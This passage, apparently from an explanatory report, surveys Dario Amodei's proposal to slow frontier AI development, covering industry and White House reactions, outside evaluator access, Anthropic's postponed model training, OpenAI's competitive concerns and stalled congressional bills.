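The heads of the leading companies quickly supported Amodei in September. Alberto lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk among them, and says that President Trump rejected the slowdown. Amodei acknowledges that the White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

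Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says the companies have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and tests would restrain a company that wanted to game them. Evaluators with partial access can still report incidents, but would find it harder to confirm that a company had kept to a limit on its chips or models.

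Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. It has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

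Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News. The net delay is therefore less than six weeks, unless Anthropic extends it. Some readers had dismissed his September essay as marketing for the company's 19 November share sale. Postponing a major model right after the sale is some evidence against that reading, since new shareholders have reason to want the model released soon.

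Companies find it hard to slow down further on their own. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that all the leading developers will find it difficult to agree on one. OpenAI's own plan relies on shared industry standards, while Amodei wants a law and says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

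Congress has not passed any proposal to slow frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats will control both chambers from January and their leaders want a bill. The White House may still resist it. Some Democrats consider the plan from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes stopping development because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.
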